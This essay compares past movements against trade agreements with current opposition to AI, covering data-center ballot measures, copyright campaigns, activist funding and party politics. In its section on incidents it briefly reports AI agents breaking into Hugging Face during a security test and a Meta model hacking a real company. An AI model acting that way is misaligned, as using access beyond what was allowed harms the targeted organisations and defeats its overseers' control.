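British artists campaigned against a December 2024 government proposal to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. More than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest, newspapers ran a joint campaign, and the House of Lords voted repeatedly to add a rule to a bill requiring companies to disclose which works they had used. The House of Commons removed the rule each time, and the bill passed in June 2025 without it. But ministers stopped describing the opt-out plan as their preferred choice. Like the trade coalition in Congress, the artists blocked a change they opposed but could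 not get the new rule they wanted. They had help from some AI companies, which also disliked the plan and wanted a broader exception.

### Data centers, from Peculiar to the ballot

Early in 2024, residents of Peculiar, a small town in Missouri, learned that Diode Ventures wanted to build a $1.5 billion data center there. Nondisclosure agreements kept their elected representatives from sharing the details. A woman from Chesterton, Indiana, who had helped defeat a similar project, gave the residents her campaign materials. That October the town's board removed data centers from its list of permitted land uses, which ended the project.

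The residents had to persuade only a majority of a small board whose members they could vote out. The town lost nothing it already had by refusing, whereas closing an existing employer would have eliminated jobs. Diode could look for another site, so it had less reason to fight than a company with no alternative.

On April 7, 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, required the city to get their approval before granting certain tax incentives. *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America's first anti-data center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) describes the vote as apparently the first of its kind in an American municipality. It gave residents a say over future subsidies but did not stop the data center campus already planned for the city. Ballot measures spread partly because other approaches failed. MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation, reported that communities turned to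 them after Maine's governor vetoed a statewide data center moratorium.

Accounts of the November votes seem to contradict each other. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 41 measures in ten states, and Newsweek's later coverage says that voters backed limits in all but one. Other reports give 27 approvals, or 13 states. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, supplies the breakdown for Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections:

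| Votes in 2026 | Measures | Voters favored limits |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 3 | 6 | 6 |
| November 3, restrictions approved | 27 | 27 |
| November 3, proposals favorable to data centers defeated | 13 | 13 |
| November 3, proposed review requirement defeated in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | 0 |
| Scheduled for December | 3 | Not in these counts |

On November 3, voters took the side that restricted data centers on 40 ballot measures, passing 27 and rejecting 13. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) counts measures in 13 states, which matches Ballotpedia's figure for the whole year. Two weeks before the election, *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash* (Merino, 2026) had reported 41 measures in eight states.

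Counting 40 wins also overstates the effect, since nine of the 40 votes were non-binding. Of the 27 approvals, five were full bans and twelve were partial bans, most of them in Ohio. Three measures in Maine imposed six-month pauses. Some Ohio towns were rejecting a project, but others acted before anyone had proposed one, and a ban changes little where nobody wants to build.

A good year for Democrats does not seem to explain the results. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote. Towns with organized opponents are more likely to have a measure on the ballot, so these towns may not be typical. But voters also rejected every measure meant to help data centers, including four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio.

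City councils have continued to restrict data centers without a public vote. Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026) reported that Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium on November 9 to June 30, 2027. LAist's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans that Californian officials had passed or proposed since June. Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) reported that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, but that governors were hesitant to follow New York's example.

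### How quickly each campaign won

| Campaign | First organized action | First win | Time | Larger demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment agreement | Early 1997 | Talks end, December 1998 | Under 2 years | None |
| Debt relief | 1996 | Cologne promise, June 1999 | 3 years | Lenders' debts canceled after 9 years |
| AIDS medicines | December 1998 | Doha declaration, November 2001 | 2 years 11 months | Export rule permanent after 18 years |
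| Writers | May 2023 | Contract, September 2023 | Under 5 months | Ban on training with scripts not won |
| Authors against Anthropic | August 2024 | Settlement, September 2025 | 13 months | Ban on unlicensed training not won |
| Peculiar | Early 2024 | Zoning change, October 2024 | Under 1 year | National moratorium not won |

The AI campaigns reached their first wins faster than the debt and medicines campaigns, mostly because their demands were smaller. The writers bargained with a few companies, while the debt and medicines campaigns needed several governments to agree. Those two campaigns won something more valuable than the general campaigns did, but no sooner. Jubilee 2000 waited slightly longer for the Cologne promise than opponents of NAFTA did for their side agreements.

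### Forty-three disputes over AI

Pi and colleagues' dataset allows a wider comparison, but it is a poor guide to how often campaigns succeed. They searched a public database of AI incidents, two earlier academic studies and news coverage, and kept only disputes in which identifiable people made a specific demand of an identifiable company or government. They chose 43 of 87 candidates, stopping when more cases no longer added new kinds of behavior.

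This method suits a study of how disputes unfold. But it excludes most general campaigns by requiring a specific demand, so the dataset cannot show directly that narrow campaigns do better. The earlier studies also covered algorithms that institutions had abandoned, which probably adds successes to the dataset. The dataset omits complaints that never reached the press, and it predates the 2026 ballot measures. A few durations differ between the paper's tables.

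In the paper's main table, 16 of the 43 disputes led an institution to abandon a system or project, and in all 16 opponents were objecting to a particular system, contract or site. In August 2020, for example, Britain's government withdrew an algorithm that had lowered nearly 40% of students' exam grades. It had an alternative, teachers' assessments, and switched to them within days. The researchers think it matters a great deal whether such an alternative exists and whether people can trace the harm to a specific decision.

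Lawsuits took longer. In 2012, disabled people in Idaho challenged the formula that set their home-care budgets. They won a settlement in 2017, but the state had not fully complied by 2026. Arkansas residents fought a similar system for seven years. Courts can order changes that a company or agency would not make voluntarily, but someone then has to enforce them. Supporters of the Doha declaration faced a similar delay.

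Unions and other groups of workers took part in 14 of the disputes and got a concrete result in 11. Opponents got a concrete result in 19 of the other 29. The difference is too small to mean much in a sample chosen this way.

Two disputes at Google are a better test, because employees used similar tactics against the same company. In the spring of 2018 more than 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, and several resigned. Within three months Google said it would not renew the contract. Since 2021 hundreds of workers have protested without success against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. To end Nimbus, Google would have had to break the contract, which forbids it to cut off service because of a boycott, whereas it only had to let the Maven contract expire.

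The 2023 pause letter made a fairly specific demand of companies that had the power to grant it, but it failed. Pi and colleagues attribute this to harms that had not yet happened and to a demand that threatened the whole industry's business. Narrowness thus helps mainly because a narrow demand is usually easy to accept, and a precise demand that requires a large sacrifice loses this advantage.

### Do narrow wins slow AI?

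Most of these wins change where companies build AI, what they pay, or how they may use it in one workplace. Google employees got their company out of Project Maven, a goal many of them held for its own sake, but the Pentagon gave the work to other contractors, including the data company Palantir.

Refusing data centers could delay AI if enough places did it. Suppose a company plans ten data centers of equal size, towns refuse two, and each replacement opens six months late. The average delay across all ten is only 1.2 months. The harm to the company would be much greater if towns refused the site where it planned to train its next model. Refusals would also cause longer delays as alternatives ran out, because good sites need land, water and a strong connection to the power grid.

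So far, companies that are refused a data center in one place can build in another. *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) summarizes Politico's reporting that the election results are unlikely to stop the spread of data centers but could make them more expensive, and that the largest companies may move to states with fewer restrictions. A refusal still gives the neighbors what they wanted, because the noise and the demand for water go elsewhere.

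Congress may raise data centers' costs further. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) describes one bill that would make data centers using at least 150 megawatts pay the grid costs they cause, and another that would keep new facilities of 20 megawatts or more off the grid. Senate Democrats blocked a weaker bill that would have required states only to consider how to divide electricity costs. Companies with enough money could pay these costs or generate their own power, while smaller competitors might have to drop out.

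Licensing fees and severance payments work in a similar way. They compensate some of the people AI harms and may make companies automate a little more slowly where the savings are small, but they will hardly stop a company that expects to replace a whole department. Copyright settlements may even work against safety activists by strengthening the largest laboratories, which can afford licenses that a new competitor cannot.

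A national moratorium on new data centers would do more than a local one, and support for it is growing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for it, and Senator Josh Hawley backed the idea on November 11. But it has to pass Congress, which is harder than getting a single local body to agree. Even then, companies could keep running their existing data centers, fit them with better chips, and build new ones abroad.

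## Why mass protest fades and what remains

A national moratorium on data centers, like any strong federal law on AI, would probably need a campaign lasting several years. The big American marches against the trade institutions lasted less than two years, from Seattle in November 1999 to the summer of 2001, but many of the groups behind them were still fighting trade agreements in 2015.

### Three weeks in Washington

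The World Bank and the IMF planned to hold their annual meetings in Washington on September 29 and 30, 2001, and 29 American organizations had agreed to sponsor protests. In *Global Justice Protesters Respond to the September 11th Terrorist Attacks*, the sociologists Gillham and Edwards traced what these groups did in the three weeks after the attacks by reading the organizers' email lists, sitting in on meetings and interviewing six leaders.

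Until September 11, 2001, the coalition had been growing more mainstream. At earlier protests, the AFL-CIO and the Sierra Club had kept some distance from the people planning blockades. In 2001, large national groups agreed for the first time to plan formally with smaller ones, although they would sponsor only the legal events. World Bank and IMF officials were worried enough to cut their meetings to two days and move them to their own buildings. The organizers had called a press conference for 11 a.m. on September 11 and listed AFL-CIO president John Sweeney as a speaker.

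The AFL-CIO decided the next day to pull out. Its closest partners agreed to wait until September 17 so that every departing group could announce together, but Sweeney announced the AFL-CIO's withdrawal on September 14. Friends of the Earth, the Sierra Club, Greenpeace and Oxfam quickly followed. On September 15 about 150 people from the remaining groups met and withdrew the coalition's support for the demonstrations planned for September 30. The World Bank and the IMF also canceled their meetings.

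The large groups had the most to lose because they lobbied the same officials on many other issues. Marching against the government's financial policies so soon after the attacks could have hurt their standing on all those issues. The AFL-CIO was also mourning 634 dead union members, and it moved its staff and money to disaster relief.

Anarchist groups stayed because their supporters would have seen canceling as surrender. Essential Action and Global Exchange also stayed. They were not radical, but they had secure income. Essential Action's money came mostly from Public Citizen's foundation, and Global Exchange earned much of its income from educational tours and merchandise. Both had ties to the Green Party, so they worried less about offending Democrats.

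### Where the marchers went

Hadden and Tarrow (2007), in *Spillover or Spillout?*, asked why the American movement weakened while the European one flourished. They compared the two and examined their own data on organizing in Seattle after 1999. They blamed a more repressive climate for protests against international institutions, politicians who linked such protests to terrorism, and what they call spillout, in which activists move to a related movement and leave the old one depleted. The older term "spillover" describes movements that strengthen each other by sharing people and ideas. They ruled out a general decline in American activism because the campaign against the Iraq war was large.

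Spillout probably best explains the difference from Europe, because European protesters also faced the other two problems. Italian police had killed a protester in Genoa in July 2001, and after September 11 Italy's prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, saw a "singular coincidence" between the attacks and the anti-globalization protests, according to SSRC's *The Shifting Grounds for Transnational Civic Activity*. Yet in November 2002 the movement held its first European Social Forum, a mass conference of activist groups, in Florence, where activists called for the worldwide protests against the Iraq war on February 15, 2003. Europeans could therefore oppose the war through the movement's own institutions. The first United States Social Forum did not meet until 2007, and by then many American activists had joined separate antiwar groups.

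In *Between the Spillover and the Spillout*, Navrátil (2010) found that between 2003 and 2009 the Czech movement's protests shifted to the issue of war, but its members kept their old identity. He argues that a movement can stop holding street protests on its original issue without ceasing to exist.

Some writers still date the American movement's end to September 11. On the tenth anniversary, the journalist Dan Denvir called it a "political casualty" of the war on terror. Engler replied in *The Legacy of “Anti-Globalization”* that the movement had continued in other forms. The World Social Forum, the global version of the Florence conference, drew about 12,000 people in January 2001, 60,000 a year later and as many as 150,000 by the middle of the decade. Up to 250,000 people marched for debt relief before the Gleneagles summit in 2005. The planned free trade area for the Americas collapsed,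 and anti-sweatshop campaigners built up the Worker Rights Consortium, which monitors the factories that make university clothing.

Much of this happened abroad. The main American street protest on Engler's list was in Miami in 2003, against the free trade area, where some 15,000 demonstrators faced about 2,500 police, according to In The Fray's *The battle after Seattle* (2003). The crowd was less than half the size of Seattle's. Engler counts the collapse of the free trade area as a victory for the movement but accepts that Latin America's turn to the left had much to do with it. The SSRC essay, written while the talks were still going on, described Brazil's objections as a bigger obstacle than activists' lobbying.

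American protest may also have peaked before the attacks. Seattle Weekly's *Is This What Failure Looks Like?* argues that it was already starting to "sputter", because rougher policing attracted young street fighters and put off middle-class families. Gillham and Edwards's account suggests otherwise, at least in Washington, where 200 volunteers were about to visit 10,000 union households to recruit marchers.

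September 11 ended the large American marches against the trade institutions, but Public Citizen's trade staff, the unions' trade specialists and the Citizens Trade Campaign kept working. The coalition against fast track was far larger in 2015 than in 2002. People who went on to build institutions got little credit for it. Engler notes that critics first faulted the movement for hopping from summit to summit, then took the end of the summit protests as proof that it was dead.

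### When protesters' party wins

The antiwar movement, which had drawn many activists away from the trade issue, lost most of its protesters within a few years. For *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention*, Heaney and Rojas (2011) surveyed 5,398 demonstrators at 27 antiwar protests between January 2007 and December 2009, asking about their party, their reasons for coming and their views on the war. They also interviewed 40 movement leaders.

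The largest of these antiwar protests, on January 27, 2007, drew more than 100,000 people, less than three months after Democrats won control of Congress. By October 2009 protests drew only hundreds, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Econlib (2011), and the Democratic share of the crowd had fallen from about half to about a fifth. *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (University of Michigan, 2011) reports that Democrats fell from 37% of protesters in January 2009, when Barack Obama took office, to 19% that November, while members of third parties rose from 16% to 34%.

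The wars had not ended. Obama kept to the Bush administration's timetable for leaving Iraq and sent more troops to Afghanistan. Heaney and Rojas found that hostility to Republicans had made Democrats more likely to march, and conclude that many stopped protesting because their party had won, though policy had changed little. The leading coalition, United for Peace and Justice, once had paid staff and a budget of more than $1 million, but by 2010 it had only volunteers, no headquarters and less than $100,000, according to *How Partisanship Killed the Anti-War Movement*, Reason's review of Heaney and Rojas's later book.

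Democrats' departure cannot directly account for the whole decline, because most other protesters seem to have stopped coming too. If half of the 100,000 people at the January 2007 march were Democrats, 50,000 were not. If 500 people came to a protest in October 2009 and a fifth were Democrats, only 400 were not. Heaney and Rojas argue that losing the Democrats broke up the coalition that had organized everyone else. That is plausible, but the financial crisis and the fall in American deaths in Iraq probably kept people home too. The surveys reached only people who came, so they can't show why others stopped coming.

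The trade coalition did not shrink this way under Obama. Three times as many groups joined the coalition against fast track in 2015, when Obama asked for it, as in 2007, when George W. Bush was president. Signing a letter takes much less effort than marching, but the unions also spent money. That money came from their members' dues whichever party held the White House. Most House Democrats opposed the bill, so a Democrat could fight it without feeling disloyal to the party.

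### Who pays for the AI opposition

Gates (2026) says in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that AI groups that organize the public have much less money than the rest of the AI safety field. Gates, who once ran such a group, says shortages make organizers too cautious to act when an opportunity comes, and that they need money within weeks. Most of the groups in the post wrote their own entries and have an interest in this conclusion. But a shortage of money would help explain why a September surge in sign-ups led to such small marches.

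Money for elections is much easier to find. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes several new super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that back candidates who favor AI safety rules. One announced $4 million in spending. Another, the Anthropic-backed Public First, gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the California legislator who wrote SB 1047. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have also given money to the pro-safety side.

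Donors whose wealth is in AI companies may sincerely want safety rules, but most would probably hesitate to pay for a campaign to freeze their employers' work. A fall in the companies' value would also leave them with less to give. Steelworkers' dues never depended on importers' profits, so the nearest parallel in the trade fight is the environmental groups that took donations from companies that stood to gain from NAFTA. Those groups ended up on the moderate side.

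Many of the newer groups rely on professional staff. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which is separate from the declaration with a similar name, has more than 50 member organizations, a chief executive and an executive director. One of its programs develops messages meant to move people "from concern to action". Pull The Plug's *About Us* lists a team of five in Britain and says the group is funded by memberships, foundations and individual gifts. Staff can keep lobbying when nobody is marching, as the trade coalition's staff did, but they can't strike, and legislators don't fear their votes.

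A wealthy patron can make a group sturdier in some ways. In September 2001, Essential Action kept going on foundation money, while the AFL-CIO, with millions of members, was the first to leave. Groups with a few donors can ignore the public's mood as long as they keep those donors' support. A change in the Future of Life Institute's priorities, for instance, could damage the alliance behind the declaration more than a hostile press could.

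### War, recession and a Democratic Congress

PauseAI's supporters may drift away to other causes, but PauseAI itself works only on AI. Unions, environmental groups and Public Citizen have other causes, and in a crisis they would have the same reasons to leave that large groups had in 2001. The AI opposition could then lose its largest groups and keep its most committed ones, which would make it look more extreme.

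The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, has not had this effect so far. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), summarizing an article by the journalist Casey Newton, lists the war, high prices, corruption and anger at the White House's support for the AI industry among the reasons voters punished Republicans. Voters could evidently care about both the war and AI. An attack on the United States or a confrontation with China would be a better parallel to 2001. The Bush administration presented free trade that year as part of the answer to terrorism, and a future administration could present faster AI development as national defense. Opponents of AI safety activists can already use the firebomb at Sam Altman's home to associate them with violence, as Berlusconi did with anti-globalization protesters.

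The effect of a recession is harder to predict. Families worried about rent may have less time for protest, and unions and donors would have less money. But if employers replaced workers with AI, the recession would give people a reason to join. The outcome would depend on whom people blamed.

Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027 with a Republican still in the White House, as they did in January 2007. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, expects the party to use its committees and subpoenas to examine the industry. Two days after its march on January 27, 2007, the antiwar movement sent 1,000 activists to lobby Congress, but its leaders soon stopped organizing lobby days, and Democrats in Congress went on funding the war. Opponents of advanced AI who see executives questioned on television may likewise decide that their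 representatives are dealing with the problem. Newton points out that Congress argued about social media for years after 2016 and never passed meaningful regulation, so hearings can go on for a long time without producing a law.

The AI opposition is less partisan than the antiwar movement was. More than half of Republicans think AI is developing too quickly, and a Democratic victory would give opponents like Steve Bannon no reason to stop. But Democrats are the largest group of supporters, and some of them may dislike AI mainly because Trump promotes it. They would be more likely to leave if a Democrat became president in January 2029 than if the party only won Congress, since antiwar protests continued for some time in 2007 after Democrats won Congress.

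### Incidents that bring people back

Trade protesters depended on summits, which officials could move to Qatar or a mountain resort. Opponents of AI can also organize in response to accidents, which nobody schedules. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Within weeks one of Meta's models had hacked a real company. The campaign group WeMove Europe responded with a petition, *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), which called this the third such case in a few weeks. It asked the European Union to lead efforts toward a temporary pause, until companies can prove to independent evaluators that their systems are safe. Huck reported that volunteers organized an emergency protest in Britain after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic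 with his warning about extinction.

The incidents also affected political funding. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes most AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Hashim and Irwin blame its troubles mainly on its failure to foresee such incidents and the backlash they would cause. Their reporting also describes a revolt by OpenAI's staff and donors upset by partisan spending, so the incidents were not the only cause.

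Incidents renew attention, but that attention does not always last or lead to action. Two months after PauseAI's British branch saw a surge in sign-ups, only about 1,000 people came to its rally. Each new break-in may shock people less than the last if nobody they know is hurt. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that large majorities want more caution but that the issue is not yet "extremely important" to them. He thinks politicians particularly fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. If he is right, an incident could move legislators to act even when nobody protests.

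Safety activists also risk losing people who took their most urgent forecasts literally. Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who believes extinction could come within two years, told Huck that she cries about it a few times a week. Few people can keep up that intensity for long, and some may leave the movement if 2028 passes without a catastrophe, even if the danger is no smaller.

### What to watch in 2027

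| What to watch | Sign of decline | Sign of persistence |
|---|---|---|
| The next serious AI incident | Far fewer sign-ups than in September 2026 | Similar sign-ups, and rallies well above 1,000 people |
| Lobbying of the new Congress | Groups stop after the first hearings | Regular lobby days that press Democrats as hard as Republicans |
| Unions in the freeze campaign | The nurses' union is still the only one | Several large unions join and pay for staff |
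| Money | Several groups lay off staff when one donor leaves | Dues and small gifts cover more of the salaries |
| Republican supporters | Conservative groups leave the joint events | They help organize the next assembly |
| A weak federal law | Groups declare victory and cut their campaigns | Groups start work on a stronger law |

Small marches alone would be weak evidence of decline, since the trade coalition grew for years after its marches stopped. The response to a weak law would be better evidence, because supporters would have to choose between defending their party and criticizing it. Heaney and Rojas suggest that the antiwar movement should have run more primary challengers against Democrats who supported the war and raised money from people outside the party's donor network. They also warn against shunning parties altogether, as the Occupy Wall Street protesters did in 2011, losing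 many allies. Supporters could face this choice soon, because Newsroom America reports that the journalist Shakeel Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill on advanced models in early 2027.

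## How opposition enters party platforms

An American movement that wants a national law usually has to get it through the Democrats or the Republicans, because third parties win almost no seats. In party conversion, a major party adopts a movement's demand, first as its stated position and then as its governing policy. On trade, this happened in about five steps: some places lost jobs, some voters there changed party, candidates noticed, the parties rewrote their platforms, and presidents changed policy. This took more than two decades, and the Republicans, who had supplied most of the votes for NAFTA, ended up moving further than the Democrats whom the trade coalition had lobbied.

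### From lost jobs to lost votes

Jiwon Choi, Ilyana Kuziemko, Ebonya Washington and Gavin Wright studied the first two steps in *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals* (2024). They ranked counties by how many people worked in 1990 in industries that NAFTA would open to Mexican competition, such as clothing and textiles, and compared exposed counties with the rest each year before and after the agreement took effect. In the most exposed quarter of counties, employment fell by roughly 5% to 8% relative to the least exposed quarter, and it did not recover. Government aid offset only a small part of the loss.

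The exposed counties had long voted Democratic, but they began to leave the party in the mid-1990s, and by 2000 most of their House votes went to Republicans. Many of these counties are in the South, which was turning Republican for other reasons, so the comparison between counties is not conclusive. But Choi and her colleagues also used a survey of the same people in 1992 and 1994. Respondents who wanted limits on imports moved toward the Republicans between those years, when Congress debated and passed NAFTA. The shift was larger among white voters, especially men and people without a college degree, and among social conservatives. Supporters of import limits apparently blamed the party of the president who had signed NAFTA, although more Republicans than Democrats in Congress had voted for it.

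In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi studied how imports from China affected American elections. An American industry might lose ground to imports because it was badly run, which could affect local politics in other ways. They therefore counted only the growth in Chinese imports that also appeared in eight other rich countries, since China's own rise probably caused it. Between 2000 and 2016, counties more exposed to these imports shifted toward the Republican presidential candidate. In House elections, exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, and those with a nonwhite majority became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat.

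"A Note on the Effect of Rising Trade Exposure on the 2016 Presidential Election" estimates that if Chinese imports had grown half as fast, Hillary Clinton would have won the presidency by carrying Michigan, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and North Carolina. Donald Trump won the first three by less than one point each, so many other changes could also have reversed the result, and the estimate doesn't show that trade had a large effect on votes.

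Voters exposed to import competition seem to have been willing to support whichever party offered them protection, or at least looked less responsible for their losses. In *Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence US Elections?* (2022), Yi Che, Yi Lu and colleagues found that in the decade after 2000, counties more exposed to Chinese competition gave Democrats a larger share of the House vote. Democrats in Congress were more likely than Republicans to support limits on imports during that period. Democrats' advantage in these counties faded after 2010.

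Ansolabehere and Aviña present evidence that job losses in a county barely predicted its residents' views on trade. This can be reconciled with the findings above if hardship changes people's votes without changing their opinion of trade. Colantone, Ottaviano and Stanig (2021) propose an explanation of that kind in *The Backlash of Globalization*. Someone who loses a job may not know whether imports, machines or a bad manager caused it, but can still be drawn to a candidate who promises protection in general.

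They also measured the size of the shift in 23 rich democracies between 1980 and 2019, using a database that counts the statements in party manifestos by subject. For each party in each election, they compared the number of protectionist and isolationist statements with the number in favor of open trade and international cooperation. They added a half to each number, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, then subtracted the natural logarithm of the second from that of the first. A manifesto with ten statements of the first kind and four of the second scores about 0.85, and a manifesto with four of the first and ten of the second scores about −0.85. A country's score is the average of its parties' scores, weighted by their votes. If the party with the first manifesto won 60% of the vote and the party with the second won 40%, the country would score about 0.17.

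The average isolationism score fell until the early 1990s and rose from the middle of that decade. The combined vote of parties on the isolationist side rose from about 30% to about 60%. Right-wing parties accounted for most of the increase until the 2008 financial crisis, after which left-wing parties such as Podemos in Spain and Syriza in Greece grew too. Legislatures and governments also became more isolationist. But the scores also count statements about national sovereignty and the European Union, so a party could score as isolationist while saying little about tariffs.

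In the studies that Colantone and colleagues review, exposure to trade increased support for isolationist parties on the right but did not explain the growth of isolationist parties on the left, which owed more to spending cuts after the crisis. Exposure to industrial robots also increased support for the nationalist right. Most members of the anti-globalization movement were on the left, but the losses it had warned about mainly strengthened parties that opposed immigration and had little interest in workers abroad.

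In countries that give parties seats in proportion to their votes, unhappy voters could often support a new party, while Americans had to change one of the two major parties.

### The Democrats' victory in 2006

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2006, gaining 31 seats in the House and six in the Senate. By Public Citizen's count, critics of trade agreements replaced supporters in about three dozen races. Those critics included Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who had led the House opposition to the Central American trade agreement and took a Senate seat from a Republican.

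Public Citizen had an interest in a high count, and voters in the exit polls gave most weight to corruption, terrorism, the economy and the war in Iraq. In their first hundred hours in session, the new House leaders passed bills on the minimum wage, student loans and other subjects, but none on trade agreements.

They did have leverage, because George W. Bush wanted Congress to approve agreements with Peru, Panama, Colombia and South Korea. On May 10, 2007, Democratic leaders and the administration announced new terms for all four. Each country would have to adopt and enforce the basic labor rights recognized by the International Labour Organization, including the right to organize. A government that violated these labor requirements or certain environmental treaties could face the same penalties as one that broke a commercial rule. The deal also relaxed some of the patent rules that delayed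 generic medicines in the poorer countries.

Unions had been asking for labor standards with real penalties since the NAFTA talks, so this was a clear improvement on the side agreements. But a complaint could succeed only if the violation affected trade between the two countries. In 2017 the United States lost the first labor case it had taken to a trade panel, against Guatemala under the Central American agreement, partly because it could not prove an effect on trade.

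The deal also divided the party. On November 8, 2007, the House approved the Peru agreement by 285 to 132, but Democrats voted against it, 116 to 109. They were more united in delaying other trade measures. Fast track expired in mid-2007, and Congress did not renew it for eight years. When Bush submitted the Colombia agreement over Democrats' objections in April 2008, the House suspended the deadline for voting on it.

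### Obama's promise

In February 2008, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton were competing for votes in Ohio, which had lost many factory jobs. In a debate in Cleveland that month, Obama said he would use the threat of leaving NAFTA as a "hammer" to get labor and environmental standards that governments would enforce. Within days, a leaked Canadian memo showed that his adviser Austan Goolsbee had met with Canadian consular officials, who came away thinking Obama's talk about NAFTA was mostly campaign positioning. Obama won the presidency, and in April 2009 his trade representative said there were no plans to reopen the agreement.

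Barack Obama was elected president on a promise to change trade policy but continued it in office, sending Congress the agreements with South Korea, Colombia and Panama in 2011. He had obtained better terms for American carmakers from Korea, enough for the United Auto Workers to endorse that agreement, and a plan from Colombia to protect union members. Most House Democrats still objected, and only 31 voted for the Colombia agreement.

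Democratic opposition hardened when President Obama asked for fast-track authority to finish the Trans-Pacific Partnership. Republican leaders had linked the bill to aid for workers displaced by trade, which Democrats normally supported. On June 12, 2015, House Democrats voted against the aid to defeat the whole package, and the aid failed by 126 to 302. Republicans then separated the two measures, and fast track passed the House six days later by 218 to 208, with 28 Democrats in favor.

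Hillary Clinton had praised the Trans-Pacific Partnership as secretary of state, but she came out against it in October 2015, while Bernie Sanders was campaigning against her on trade. Donald Trump also attacked the agreement, and he won the nomination of a Republican Party whose leaders had just given Obama fast-track trade authority.

### What the platforms said

| Year | Democrats | Republicans |
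|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Amend NAFTA so that it "works better" for all three countries | More agreements to lower trade barriers |
| 2012 | Credit for the Korea, Colombia and Panama agreements; no promise to amend NAFTA | Complete the Trans-Pacific Partnership, but punish China over its currency |
| 2016 | Reject agreements that do not support good jobs; judge the Pacific agreement by that standard | Reject agreements that fail to protect US interests; no rushed vote after the election |
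| 2020 | No new agreements until the country has invested in its own competitiveness | No new platform |
| 2024 | Oppose Trump's across-the-board tariffs as a cost to families | A basic tariff on foreign goods |

Criticism of trade agreements in Democratic platforms rose and then fell. The 1996 platform counted NAFTA among Clinton's achievements, the 2008 one promised to amend it, and the 2012 one dropped that promise. A party in opposition can criticize agreements more freely than one whose president is negotiating them. In 2016 the drafters avoided the issue. Sanders's supporters proposed rejecting the Trans-Pacific Partnership outright, but the platform committee voted the proposal down because Obama still wanted Congress to pass the agreement.

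Republicans changed more abruptly. Four years after promising to complete the Pacific agreement, they nominated a candidate who promised to leave it, and they adopted platform language that both he and the party's free traders could accept. Platforms in this case followed the candidates, so anyone relying on them would have noticed the change only after primary voters had made it.

### From platform to policy

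Trump withdrew from the Pacific agreement on January 23, 2017, three days after taking office. In 2018 he began a trade war with China. Colantone and colleagues report that the average US tariff on Chinese goods rose from 3.1% in January 2018 to 21% in September 2019. His administration also blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

Within this policy, the trade coalition had the most influence on NAFTA's replacement. House Democrats refused to vote on the 2018 text until the governments strengthened it. The amended version presumes that a labor violation affects trade unless the accused country shows otherwise, which removes the obstacle that had defeated the Guatemala case. It also lets the United States act against a single Mexican factory that denies workers their rights. In February 2022, after the first such case, workers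 at a General Motors plant in Silao elected an independent union. Investors largely lost the right to take the United States or Canada to arbitration under the agreement. The House approved it in December 2019 by 385 to 41, with 193 Democrats in favor and 38 against.

Joe Biden kept Trump's tariffs on China and in 2024 quadrupled the one on Chinese electric cars to 100%. In April 2025, back in office, Trump announced tariffs of at least 10% on goods from nearly every country. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency-powers law he had used did not authorize them. He replaced them with a temporary tariff under another law, and his tariffs on steel and cars, which had a different legal basis, stayed in place.

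By then the public had turned against the tariffs. *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (Boak, 2026) describes an Associated Press survey of about 100,000 voters in the November midterms. Voters from California to Mississippi broadly agreed that the tariffs had done more harm than good, and about two-thirds said Trump's policies had fueled inflation. Shoppers had never noticed the benefit of free trade, but they saw prices rise, or at least had someone to blame for it.

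### Whose victory was it?

Members of the trade coalition can make a good case that they won. They had argued since 1991 that trade agreements cost jobs and gave investors too much power, and by 2016 both presidential candidates agreed that the agreements cost jobs. Obama could not get the Pacific agreement through Congress in his last year, and the Republican leaders who might have helped him saw no majority for it. Twenty-five years of letters, lobbying and primary campaigns had made voting for a trade agreement politically dangerous for most Democrats. The terms added to NAFTA's replacement in 2019 came almost directly from demands that unions and Public Citizen had made for years.

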